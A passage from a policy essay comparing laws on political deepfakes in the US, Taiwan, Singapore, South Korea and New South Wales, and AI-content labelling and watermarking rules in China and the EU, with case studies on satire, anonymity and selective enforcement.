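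The change also removes truth as a defence. Even if the ministry did hide the deaths, the video is still a fabrication, so its maker can be guilty. When New South Wales debated its 2026 ban, the opposition proposed a defence of substantial truth or fair comment. The government rejected it, according to *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026), a research paper for the state's parliament.

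A ban on every fabrication would cover jokes and impressions, so legislators usually limit it to material that is "realistic", "deceptive" or likely to harm a candidate. Someone then has to judge whether a particular item meets these conditions.

### How much the conditions exclude

Roth and Gotsis summarise a study in which researchers sorted about 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by whether they could deceive viewers and whether they flattered the politician.

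| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially deceptive | 11.6% | 10.1% |
| Not meant to deceive | 34.8% | 43.5% |

A ban without conditions could cover all of these. A ban on only deceptive material would cover about 22%, and one that also required harm to the politician shown would cover about 12%. These conditions would protect most of the sample, but an official applying them in the last week of a campaign would have less time to judge each video than the researchers had. The sample is also limited because it came from a database that includes only deepfakes its compilers consider socially or politically significant.

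A ban limited to deceptive material leaves some harm unaddressed. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher who studies misinformation, told Axios that AI attack ads can work even when viewers know they are fake (Walker, 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*).

"Realistic" is also ambiguous, because a video can look real while showing something absurd. In September 2026, an AI video joked about a power shortage in the Indian state of Kerala by showing its chief minister, V.D. Satheesan, leading electricity workers in a dance routine. His face was convincing. The video carried an AI disclaimer and reportedly drew five million views within hours (Open Magazine, *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced*, 2026). Satheesan joked that he danced better than the film star Mohanlal. A less good-humoured politician could have argued that the video was realistic enough to mislead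 people, and platforms have removed milder satire of Narendra Modi.

### Four hard cases under three laws

The three laws below define a deepfake differently:

- **Minnesota (2023):** The material must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows real speech or conduct. The person sharing it must know, or have reason to know, that it is fake, lack the consent of the person shown, and intend to injure a candidate or influence an election.
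- **California's AB 2839 (2024):** The material must falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Satire is lawful with a prescribed label.
- **New South Wales (2026):** Section 189A covers AI-generated electoral material that shows a real person doing something they did not do. It exempts cartoons and animated drawings, and the written consent of the person shown is a defence.

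The first two test cases involve the same video, in which a candidate's cloned voice makes absurd confessions. Its maker labels it as parody, but another user reposts it without the label. In the third case, a tenants' group uses AI to dub a premier's real speech about rents accurately into Vietnamese, in his own voice, to persuade Vietnamese speakers to vote against him.

The fourth case is real. In December 2023, the party of Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan played a four-minute speech in his cloned voice at an online rally. Khan, who was in prison, had passed notes to his lawyers, and the party turned them into a speech in his style. Viewers saw a caption identifying the voice as AI.

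The table assumes that each case takes place during the period the law covers.

| Case | Minnesota | California | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled parody | Lawful, as a federal appeals court reads the law | Unlawful, unless the label met the state's requirements | Probably an offence, as there is no exemption for satire |
| Same parody without its label | Arguably an offence | Unlawful | Probably an offence, unless the user could not have known |
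| Real speech dubbed by critics | Unclear | Unclear | Probably an offence without the premier's consent |
| Khan's speech | Lawful, because he consented | Probably lawful, because it helped him | Lawful, if the party could prove written consent |

The dubbed speech is a hard case because the premier expressed those views but never spoke Vietnamese. The video is accurate about what he meant but fabricates what he did, so a ruling would depend on which of these the court considers. A consent rule also favours the premier, who can authorise a Vietnamese version for his own campaign and refuse one to the tenants.

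A law against making politicians appear to say things they never said aloud could stop a jailed opposition leader like Khan from using one of his few ways to address voters, unless it exempts content the politician has consented to.

### California's two laws

Much of the American litigation began with a video posted in July 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan. It was a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris in which an AI clone of her voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. In September, Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same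 day.

The first law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Federal judge John Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) permanently barred the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video platform Rumble, without deciding whether the law violated free speech. The state also agreed not to enforce it against other platforms.

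AB 2839 targeted people who post and share deepfakes. Mendez ruled it unconstitutional nine days later, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He accepted that the state had a compelling reason to protect elections. But a state that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available, and he found that California had not.

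His first objection was that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished a fabrication that could harm a candidate but not one that could help. The law also let anyone who received a deepfake sue the person who posted or reposted it, even if neither the recipient nor the candidate had been harmed. In Bangladesh, a similarly broad right to complain let party activists bring cases on behalf of offended ministers.

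Mendez also found the law too vague. He gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might win her votes among her own supporters and lose her votes among others, so nobody can say in advance whether it would harm her chances. Even the state's lawyer would not say at the hearing whether the law covered Kohls's video, although the state had argued earlier that a voter could have believed it was real.

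California pointed out that satirists could avoid liability by adding a label. Mendez replied that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke", and that the required text would fill the whole screen in many videos. He thought smaller text would not have solved the problem, because the state would still have been requiring labels on satire but not on more harmful fabrications.

### What *Alvarez* leaves room for

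The state argued that it could punish lies meant to manipulate voters. Mendez rejected this argument partly because of *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Xavier Alvarez, who sat on a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Six of the nine justices voted to strike down the federal law under which he was convicted, though they disagreed about the reasoning.

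*Alvarez* doesn't rule out every deepfake law. A state can still punish lies that cause a recognised harm, as it does with fraud, perjury and defamation. Mendez suggested that California could limit its law to false statements about when, where or how to vote, or to speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting. It could also let only the injured candidate sue. None of these versions would have let an ordinary viewer sue over the Harris parody.

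One of California's main examples was the robocalls in January 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Federal regulators later fined the consultant responsible $6 million under caller ID rules, so the authorities didn't need a deepfake law to punish him. But a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, which suggests that older criminal laws don't always work against such calls.

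Mendez's weakest argument is about fact-checking. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for the government to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to tools such as Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. Mendez noted that platforms were already adopting such tools, but that doesn't show that the corrections reach voters before an election. The state lost on this point because it had to prove that milder measures would fail.

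In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) agrees that current American doctrine protects political falsehoods made with AI, but considers this a failure of the doctrine. Mei argues that courts have struck down rules against deception on free speech grounds so often that free speech has become a general veto on regulation.

If California had also banned flattering fabrications, its law would not have been one-sided, but it would have restricted more speech.

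### One video, two results in Minnesota

Minnesota's law carries criminal penalties, and a 2024 amendment requires state and local candidates who break it to forfeit their nomination or office. Kohls challenged the law together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video.

In February 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in their case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, that a video labelled as parody is not a deepfake under the law, because the label tells viewers not to take it as fact (Colloton, 2026). Kohls therefore faced no threat of prosecution and could not sue. Franson could sue because the same video without a label was arguably a deepfake. The court noted evidence that a governor and a senator had found the video realistic.

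This reading protects satirists who label their work, without requiring California's large disclaimer. But Kohls's lawyers objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title, which disappears when someone downloads and reposts the file (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026)). The judges also described a disclaimer about edited sounds or visuals. If the labels don't stay with the video, sharing a parody could be a crime even if its author posted it lawfully.

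The court refused to suspend the law because Franson had waited sixteen months to ask, after voting for it herself. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The judges later declined to rehear the case, and the trial court is holding it for possible coordination with a challenge by X, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). In December 2025, the trial judge found that X had not shown the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*).

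### Montana's pride flags

In Montana, candidates used a deepfake law against a critic. A political committee led by Dan Bartel, a former state senator, sent mailers with altered photos that showed three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. Drew reports in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that two of the three were sitting legislators running in Republican primaries. All three complained to the state's political regulator, who wrote to the committee in April 2026 to say he was investigating.

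Just before a court hearing in August, the regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026)). The primaries were over by then. In September, a federal judge still blocked enforcement of the law against the committee and Bartel, finding that it restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough (AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*).

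The mailers weren't obviously satire. A voter who glanced at the photo of a candidate with a pride flag might well have thought it was real, and in a Republican primary that could have lost the candidate votes. The regulator took almost four months to reach his conclusion, so a speaker could hardly have been sure in advance what he would decide.

Hawaii's law applied to anyone who recklessly distributed "materially deceptive media" despite the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. A federal judge struck it down in January 2026 after the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026).

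| Law | Latest main ruling | Ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | August 2025 | Conflict with Section 230 | Blocked for X and Rumble; state agreed not to enforce it against other platforms |
| California AB 2839 | August 2025 | Free speech and vagueness | Blocked for the named plaintiffs |
| Hawaii Act 191 | January 2026 | Discrimination by content and speaker | Struck down |
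| Minnesota | February 2026 | Kohls had no standing, and Franson delayed | Still in force; constitutionality undecided |
| Montana | September 2026 | Restriction by content and viewpoint, and too broad | Blocked for the plaintiffs while the case continues |

California has appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026. The briefs described in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) concern AB 2655. A separate California law requiring candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their ads stayed in force after the first ruling against AB 2839, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

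Walker reports that about 31 states now regulate political deepfakes and at least 28 of them require disclosure. In her examples from the 2026 campaign, unlike in Montana, challengers complained about incumbents. In Texas, a Democratic candidate filed a criminal complaint against Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick over ads that showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". His campaign called the video "obvious parody" and later removed the ads. In Wisconsin, a Democrat's lawyers told Representative Derrick Van Orden to stop posting fabricated statements in her voice, and he replied with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".

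These examples suggest that American deepfake disputes aren't always between the powerful and their critics. But a complaint may not lead to a prosecution, and Walker's article doesn't show how often prosecutors act or against whom.

### Taiwan's unused procedure

Taiwan added Article 51-3 to its election law in May 2023. It works as follows:

1. A candidate who believes a recording is a deepfake asks the police for a forensic examination.
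2. If the police confirm it, the candidate asks the platform to remove it and sends a copy of the request to the Central Election Commission.
3. The platform has two days to comply, or the commission can fine it.

The forensic check protects authentic recordings. Without it, a politician caught taking a bribe on video could call the footage a deepfake and have it removed. Roth and Gotsis found 13 entries in a database of political deepfakes where someone had falsely claimed that real material was fake.

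The election commission had received no requests by May 2026. Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, argues that the protections made the law ineffective. Only candidates, prospective candidates and people involved in recall votes can use the procedure, and only after the official election notice, which is usually issued 40 to 120 days before the vote. A fabricated recording of the presidential candidate Ko Wen-je circulated in August 2023, too early for the procedure to apply.

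Lin also criticises the definition, which covers material that "convincingly performs" speech or actions that are not the person's own. It sets no standard for what is convincing, so the police have to distinguish deception from satire. They may also be unable to determine whether material is fake. In 2023 a video appeared to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice-premier, entering a hotel room with a woman, and the police said they could not establish that it was fake.

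Lin's argument about timing explains Ko's case well, but much less about recordings that appeared after the official notice. Taiwan held a legislative election in January 2024 and a series of recall votes in 2025. The hotel video is also ambiguous evidence, because if it was real, a rule that kept it online worked as intended.

Candidates may have had faster options. They can deny a recording at a press conference within hours, report it to the platform under its own rules, or make an ordinary criminal complaint. If they use Article 51-3, they must wait for the police and then up to two more days, by which time most voters interested in the recording may have seen it. If this is the main reason, giving more people access to the procedure would change little unless the procedure also became faster.

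The law could also have deterred people from making deepfakes of candidates. Lin reports that AI-made political content is common in Taiwan, which is evidence against deterrence, but much of that content may be satire or fall outside the definition. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask candidates how they responded to deepfakes during the campaign and why.

Lin wants a stronger law because foreign influence operations continue between elections. The current law has not been used, so it has not been abused, but a procedure that applied all year and protected officeholders as well as candidates would give the government many more chances to act against satire.

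### Singapore, South Korea and New South Wales

Singapore's 2024 law covers realistic online election advertising that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not say or do. The Returning Officer, the civil servant who runs the election, can order a platform or internet provider to remove it. The maximum penalty for ignoring an order is S$1 million, according to Roth and Gotsis. As under Singapore's anti-falsehood law, the executive makes the decision without a judge's prior approval.

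The Singapore law applies to flattering fabrications as well as hostile ones, so it avoids the one-sidedness that troubled Mendez but covers more speech. It excludes cartoons and other plainly unrealistic material, but it can apply to a convincing parody. In the first general election after the law passed, in May 2025, the best-known removal orders were issued under separate rules on election advertising and concerned Facebook posts by foreigners.

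South Korea bans campaigning with AI-made audio, images or video that are hard to tell from reality during the 90 days before an election. Before that period, a label is enough. Khan's speech came 53 days before Pakistan's election, so a similar ban would have covered it even though he had approved it and it carried a caption. Under a flat ban, officials don't have to judge whether viewers understood the label, but the ban prohibits honest uses of AI along with dishonest ones.

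Before South Korea's local elections in June 2026, the authorities reported a candidate to the police over an AI-generated video, apparently for the first time. OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* also mentions fines, but it is a short AI-written summary that doesn't name the candidate or their party. It therefore can't show whether the authorities treated government and opposition candidates alike.

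The New South Wales offences apply from the formal start of the election until voting ends, and a court decides whether someone has committed one. Section 189A carries up to six months in prison, a fine of A$6,600, or both. Unlike the Minnesota law, it can apply even if no reasonable person would believe the depiction. A photorealistic AI image of the premier dining with the Grim Reaper might therefore be an offence, while a hand-drawn cartoon of the same dinner would not be.

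The act exempts cartoons, but not satire in general. The government said in parliament that its bill would not suppress satire or parody, but a satirist charged under the act could not rely on that assurance. An Australian federal bill that lapsed in 2025 would have excluded communications whose main purpose was satirical, academic, educational or artistic. A purpose test protects more satire, although a propagandist could also claim to be joking.

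A second New South Wales offence, section 189B, does require that a reasonable person would believe the person, event or place shown is real. Labelling the material as digitally generated is enough to avoid the offence. The state's 2027 election will be the first real test of both offences.

### Arrests and police visits under general laws

Officials can act against an AI parody without a deepfake law. In July 2026, the Taiwanese satirist Wei Chun-yu released a video in which a close imitation of President Lai Ching-te's voice said, "My name is benzopyrene." The video promoted an opposition protest over the government's handling of cooking oil contaminated with benzopyrene, a carcinogen. Wei, a former official of the opposition Kuomintang, said police came to his home within two days and asked whether he would take the video down. According to Lin, the police said they had only wanted to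 verify the facts and had not asked him to remove it.

Article 51-3 did not apply because Lai was not a candidate in the coming local elections. The interior ministry instead said the video might involve forgery, defamation and breaches of the personal-data law. Lai's office argued that parody is protected but that using someone's voice without permission is not. Under that argument, most AI voice parodies would be unlawful, because few politicians would consent to them. The voice was realistic, but no listener could have taken the president's statement that he was a chemical literally.

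The video stayed online. The Kuomintang accused the government of selective enforcement. Evidence that police ignored similar imitations of opposition leaders would strengthen that accusation.

In May 2025, Indonesian police arrested a student at the Bandung Institute of Technology over an AI-made image of President Prabowo Subianto kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. They used the country's general law on electronic information, including its provisions on indecent content and on manipulating electronic data so that it appears authentic. The manipulation offence carries up to 12 years in prison. Police released her within days, after public criticism. The kiss was a comment on a political alliance, and it would be hard to prove that she wanted anyone to take the image for a real photograph.

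David Mokaya's trial in Kenya was over who had posted the image of Ruto's coffin, so even a precise definition of a deepfake would not have prevented it.

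## Labels, watermarks and traceable metadata

Many governments require people to label AI content instead of banning it. Under a labelling rule, Wei Chun-yu would only have had to disclose in a caption that AI had imitated President Lai's voice.

A provenance label is a visible mark, watermark or piece of metadata recording that AI made or altered something. Suppose a nurse films an empty hospital storeroom and has an AI voice read her account of the shortage, because her colleagues would recognise her own voice. Viewers might want to know whether AI made any of the video, whether the hospital has run out of supplies, and who posted it. They can answer only the first question from the caption "AI-generated voice". The hospital's managers would be most interested in who posted the video.

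### What each kind of label can reveal

The simplest provenance label is a caption, icon or spoken notice. It is only as reliable as the person who adds it, and anyone can crop or edit it out.

Signed metadata is a note stored inside a file. Many companies follow C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software that makes or edits a file writes the note and adds a cryptographic signature, a code that no longer matches if someone changes the file afterwards. Abbas and colleagues point out that this verifies which device or tool produced the file and that nobody has modified it since, but not whether the content is true. A screenshot doesn't include the note, and according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), editing or uploading an image often removes it.

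A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it survives copying and pasting. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains how the AI company marks text from its Claude models. A language model writes by choosing each word from a list of likely candidates. If "grey" and "overcast" would both fit, a random number normally determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the few words before it determine the choice instead. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the choices follow the pattern.

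Watermarks are less reliable in short texts, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a text has 20 places where two words are equally good, and the watermark's key picks one of them each time. Unedited AI text would match the key in all 20 places. A human writer would match it in about 10 by luck, and in all 20 only about once in a million texts. But if someone rewrote half of the AI's choices, about 15 would still match, and roughly 2% of human texts would match in at least 15 places. If a post had only five such places, one human-written post in 32 would match in all five.

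| Type of label | Did AI make it? | Is it true? | Who made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Yes, if whoever added it was honest | No | No |
| Text watermark | Probably, if the passage is long enough | No | No, if it contains no user data |
| Signed metadata | Yes, while the note survives | No | Only if the note includes a name or account |
| Metadata with a unique number | Yes, while the note survives | No | Yes, if a company can match the number to an account |

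Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or their conversation. But police who detected it would still know which AI company to approach. If that company had kept the conversation, a court might order it to search for the text.

### Why labelling looks safer than judging truth

Like a deepfake ban, a labelling rule doesn't require officials to decide whether claims about the government are true. If a nurse criticises the government online, officials only have to find out whether she used AI without disclosing it. Unlike a ban, the rule lets her keep all of her criticism online if she adds a caption.

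Truth is no defence under a labelling rule either, so an accurate video breaks the rule if its maker forgets the caption. Someone who didn't use AI may also find it hard to prove that they didn't.

The large number of possible violations makes selective enforcement easy. People in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). If just 1% of them lacked a label, there would be more than 20 million violations. Officials could pursue only the ones that embarrassed a ministry, and each case would look sound on its own.

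### China's labelling measures

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) give duties to AI services, platforms and users:

- AI services have to put hidden metadata in the files they generate. Many also have to add visible labels, especially if their output could confuse or mislead the public.
- Platforms have to check uploads for that metadata. They label a post as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected if they detect other traces of AI.
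- Users who post AI content have to declare it and use the platform's labelling tool.
- Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label.

A user can ask an AI service for a copy without a visible label. The user then becomes responsible for labeling it, and the service must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

The measures have no exception for satire and no procedure for contesting a "suspected" label. They set no penalties of their own. Article 13 leaves violations to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities to handle under other laws.

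The consequences of a missing label therefore depend on what else officials think is wrong with the post. Police could investigate an unlabelled AI video of a factory fire under the Criminal Law's offence of fabricating information about a disaster. They would still have to show that the information was false and seriously disturbed public order, but they could cite the missing label as a sign that the user meant to deceive.

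The hidden metadata is the bigger threat to anonymous critics. A mandatory national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, sets out what it must contain:

- whether the content is, may be or is suspected of being AI-generated
- the name or code of the AI service
- a unique number that the AI service gives the content
- the name or code of the platform
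- a unique number that the platform gives the content

The metadata has no field for the user's name. But the companies can probably match the numbers to accounts, and China's Cybersecurity Law requires many online services to verify their users' real identities. Xinhua, the state news agency, says the metadata is for "tracing responsibility". If the nurse used a Chinese voice tool, a copy of her video forwarded among colleagues could lead investigators back to her.

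Tracing also has legitimate uses. The number could help police find a fraudster who cloned a daughter's voice to ask her parents for money. But the standard assigns a number to everybody's AI content in advance, not just to content that police suspect is criminal.

### Whom China has punished

The best-documented cases concern companies. On 25 November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, announced action against a group of apps. Some had not added visible labels or metadata, while others had not checked for metadata or let users declare AI content. The CAC summoned the operators, set deadlines to fix the problems and removed apps from stores, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. The CAC did not disclose how many apps were involved.

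In April 2026, the CAC named three products of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, over AI-content labelling: the video editor Jianying, the character app Maoxiang and the AI generator Jimeng. Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) reports that the regulator cited the cybersecurity law, issued warnings and penalised those responsible, without giving details. Neither round of enforcement looks like action against dissent.

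The campaigns against individual accounts are much larger and harder to interpret:

- In February 2026, TechNode (2026) reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. The faults included missing labels, invented stories and impersonation of public figures.
- In early May, the CAC said it had penalised more than 98,000 accounts run by independent publishers. According to Li (2026), in *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing*, their faults included missing AI labels, unmarked fiction, and posts about news or public policy that cited no source.
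- In a separate report that month, Yicai Global (2026) counted over 68,000 accounts penalised since January in a drive to standardise labels on short videos. Some of these accounts may also be in the other totals.

Abbas and colleagues caution that such totals combine several kinds of violation, so they can't be read as counts of people punished for missing labels. Some of the examples don't raise free speech concerns, such as unlabelled AI videos of dogs cooking. Others are closer to social criticism, such as the staged scenes Li mentions of delivery drivers facing discrimination. The CAC said accounts had made these scenes to stir up division and attract views. A staged scene can mislead people, but delivery drivers do face discrimination, and fiction is a common way to criticise it.

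In June, Chinese authorities punished accounts for AI content that they said damaged the military's image. One account had invented a soldier's grieving widow to gain followers, and others had mocked military-related public figures, according to Jiang (2026) in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*. The announcement, as Jiang reports it, doesn't mention missing labels, so it is evidence that China restricts AI satire, but not that it uses the labelling measures to do so.

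None of these announcements identifies a government critic whom officials punished solely for omitting a label. Because the CAC rarely names the users it punishes, outsiders can't tell whether critics are over-represented among them. Officials could also easily cite a missing label to hide that they were punishing someone for criticism.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's rules put most of the burden on companies and professional users. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. This covers text as well as images, audio and video. The duty doesn't apply when the AI only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in.

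People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Satire is still subject to a disclosure duty, but a lighter one. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, its maker only has to disclose it in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment of the work. A small caption might be enough, and is much less intrusive than the full-screen text that worried Judge Mendez in California. But a notice in the closing credits might come too late, because viewers must be told by the time they first see the content. The word "evidently" could also exclude a deadpan parody from the lighter duty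 if viewers take a minute to recognise it.

A person who posts a deepfake on social media for non-professional reasons has no duty under the act, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The nurse could therefore post her video without a caption, but a satirist who regularly earns money from her videos would have to disclose that they are deepfakes.

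Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. AI systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

| | China's measures | EU Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | Must declare and label AI content | No duty |
| Satire | No exception | Disclosure that doesn't spoil the work |
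| Suspected AI content | Platforms must label it as suspected | No such duty |
| Unique number for each item | Required in file metadata | Not required |
| Penalties | Set by other laws | Fines under the AI Act |

An anonymous news site could find it awkward to rely on the exception for edited text. Article 50 doesn't require the site to publish its editor's name, but a regulator that questioned whether the exception applied could presumably ask who held editorial responsibility. The site could avoid that question by labelling its AI-written articles, since the label doesn't have to name anyone.

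### The dispute over marked text

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide, because it had no durable way to limit the marks to Europe. About 190 organisations, including other large AI companies, had signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply with Article 50, but the backlash focused on Claude.

Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objected that watermarking interferes with writing and that Anthropic's first announcement had not explained how the marks would work. The available evidence doesn't support the fear that watermarks make writing worse. Anthropic uses a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, and The Next Web (2026) reports that tests on roughly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini found no measurable difference in quality.

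The more serious objection is that when people use AI to polish something they wrote themselves, the watermark can't show that the ideas and evidence were theirs. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that uses Claude to clean up or translate a release. CEPA, a policy research centre, describes an analyst who spends a week on research and then asks AI to make her English sound natural.

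Anthropic says light proofreading changes too few words to leave a detectable watermark. It accepts that a translation carries the watermark throughout, because Claude chooses every word. If a dissident writes an article in Persian and uses Claude to translate it into English, the whole translation could therefore be flagged as AI text.

Some critics thought this went further than the law requires, because the law makes an exception for standard editing. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, replies that the exception allows a company to leave such text unmarked but doesn't forbid marking it. I think she is right about the wording, although that doesn't help a writer whose reputation suffers.

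A developer, Guillaume Meyer, soon released a tool that he says removes the watermark. Edwards concludes that he isn't breaking the AI Act, whose marking duties apply to providers of AI systems. She expects ordinary people to leave the marks in place while unscrupulous ones evade them. If so, the marks will mostly identify people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

She worries most that platforms will start to treat the presence or absence of a mark as evidence that content is deceptive or even untrue. She cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 that found no major platform yet filtered content by watermark.

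Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers and European civil society groups among those who can apply to use its text detector. Police might therefore be able to test a leaflet when its author can't. Access is limited because a public detector would let people keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that the EU code generally favours free public detectors but allows restricted access for this kind of text.

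### Labels that discredit real footage

A label can also discredit accurate reporting. If a platform attaches "suspected AI" to a genuine video of police beating a protester, the police can dismiss the video without explaining what it shows. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people gain from denying real evidence in this way.

The risk is greatest when platforms rely on software that guesses whether AI made something. WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video as evidence, has tested such detectors. Its *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) reports that the detectors' results vary across file types and contexts, with significant numbers of errors both in flagging real content as AI-made and in missing AI-made content. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of real videos and protesters upload 1,000 real videos, about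 30 will carry a false warning, which officials can use to cast doubt on the rest.

Real footage can also include AI edits. Tech Policy Press describes a genuine photo of a protest in Tehran that someone had altered with an editing tool. People then used AI detection to discredit the scene the photo documented. A record of the tool's changes would have let viewers check the original.

Signed metadata could help protesters prove that their footage is real, but many have good reason to remove it. A file may contain the time, place and phone model, which could help police find the person who filmed it. If viewers come to distrust any video without metadata, witnesses will have to choose between being believed and staying anonymous.

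### The Venezuelan newsreaders

After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in July 2024, the authorities arrested journalists, some of them on terrorism charges. In August, a group of independent outlets began presenting the news through two AI newsreaders, El Pana and La Chama. Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, coordinated the project. Human journalists did the reporting without having to appear on screen or use their own voices. The newsreaders told viewers that they were not real.

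A rule protects lawful anonymity if these journalists could obey it without giving the police a way to find them. A rule requiring a visible label passes this test, since the programme already disclosed its use of AI. Article 50 probably passes too. It would require a visible disclosure, and the company whose AI generated the newsreaders would have to add a machine-readable mark, but neither has to identify a journalist.

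China's measures fail the test. The AI service and the platform would each put a unique number in the video file, and police could ask both companies which accounts the numbers belonged to. India's 2026 rules, which require a permanent identifier where feasible, carry a similar risk. An AI company abroad might refuse to help the Venezuelan police, but a domestic company could hardly refuse. Removing the number might also be an offence. China bans only "malicious" removal, but the police might well treat removing a number to hide from them as malicious.

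A label can be accurate and harmless while the metadata behind it exposes someone who helped make the content. Legislators can require a label telling viewers that a newsreader is artificial without requiring metadata that identifies the scriptwriter.

### Recording how content was made

WITNESS has proposed labels that work more like a recipe, listing what AI and people each contributed and how, without naming anyone. The nurse's label might read: "Video filmed on a phone. Voice generated by AI from a human script. No AI changes to the picture." Viewers would learn that the storeroom footage is real, which the label "AI-generated" alone would obscure.

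The group makes several related recommendations:

- Provenance data should contain no personal information by default, and the people with rights in the content should control any that is added.
- Metadata should follow open standards, so that a label added in one country or app is readable in another, and should carry a signature that reveals tampering.
- AI developers should add provenance data when content is created, so that platforms don't have to rely on guesses by detection software.
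- Platforms should notify users when they remove or block content and give them a meaningful way to contest it.

In its comments on India's draft rules, WITNESS (2025) asked the government to drop automated checks on what users declare, because AI detection is imprecise. The final rules kept the checks.

Signed metadata that records how a file was made is harder to fake than a caption, but it can still be faked. Someone could play an AI video on a large screen and film it with a camera that signs its files. The signature would correctly record that the camera had filmed something, but it wouldn't show that the video was AI-generated. Edwards also notes that people have already hacked C2PA on some expensive phones.

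Leaving out names may not be enough to keep someone anonymous. If the nurse's label included the exact time and her phone model, a hospital with four nurses on the night shift could probably work out who she was. The default against including personal information would therefore have to cover times, locations and device details whenever they could identify someone.

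## Does the wording matter, or the government that uses it?

If China copied the EU's labelling rules word for word, a Chinese satirist would probably be no safer. That is an obvious objection to the many critics of anti-falsehood laws who blame abuse on poor drafting. Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko, for example, conclude that laws against harmful falsehoods don't inevitably chill speech, and that when they do, flaws in their design are often the cause. If so, better drafting could prevent a lot of abuse. But if the government matters far more than the text, better drafting may only change which charge prosecutors choose.

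### The argument for blaming the drafting

The argument depends on three claims:

1. Certain features, such as undefined harms and executive determinations, recur in laws that officials have abused.
2. They don't recur only because repressive governments write that kind of law.
3. Changing the text would change what happens to critics.

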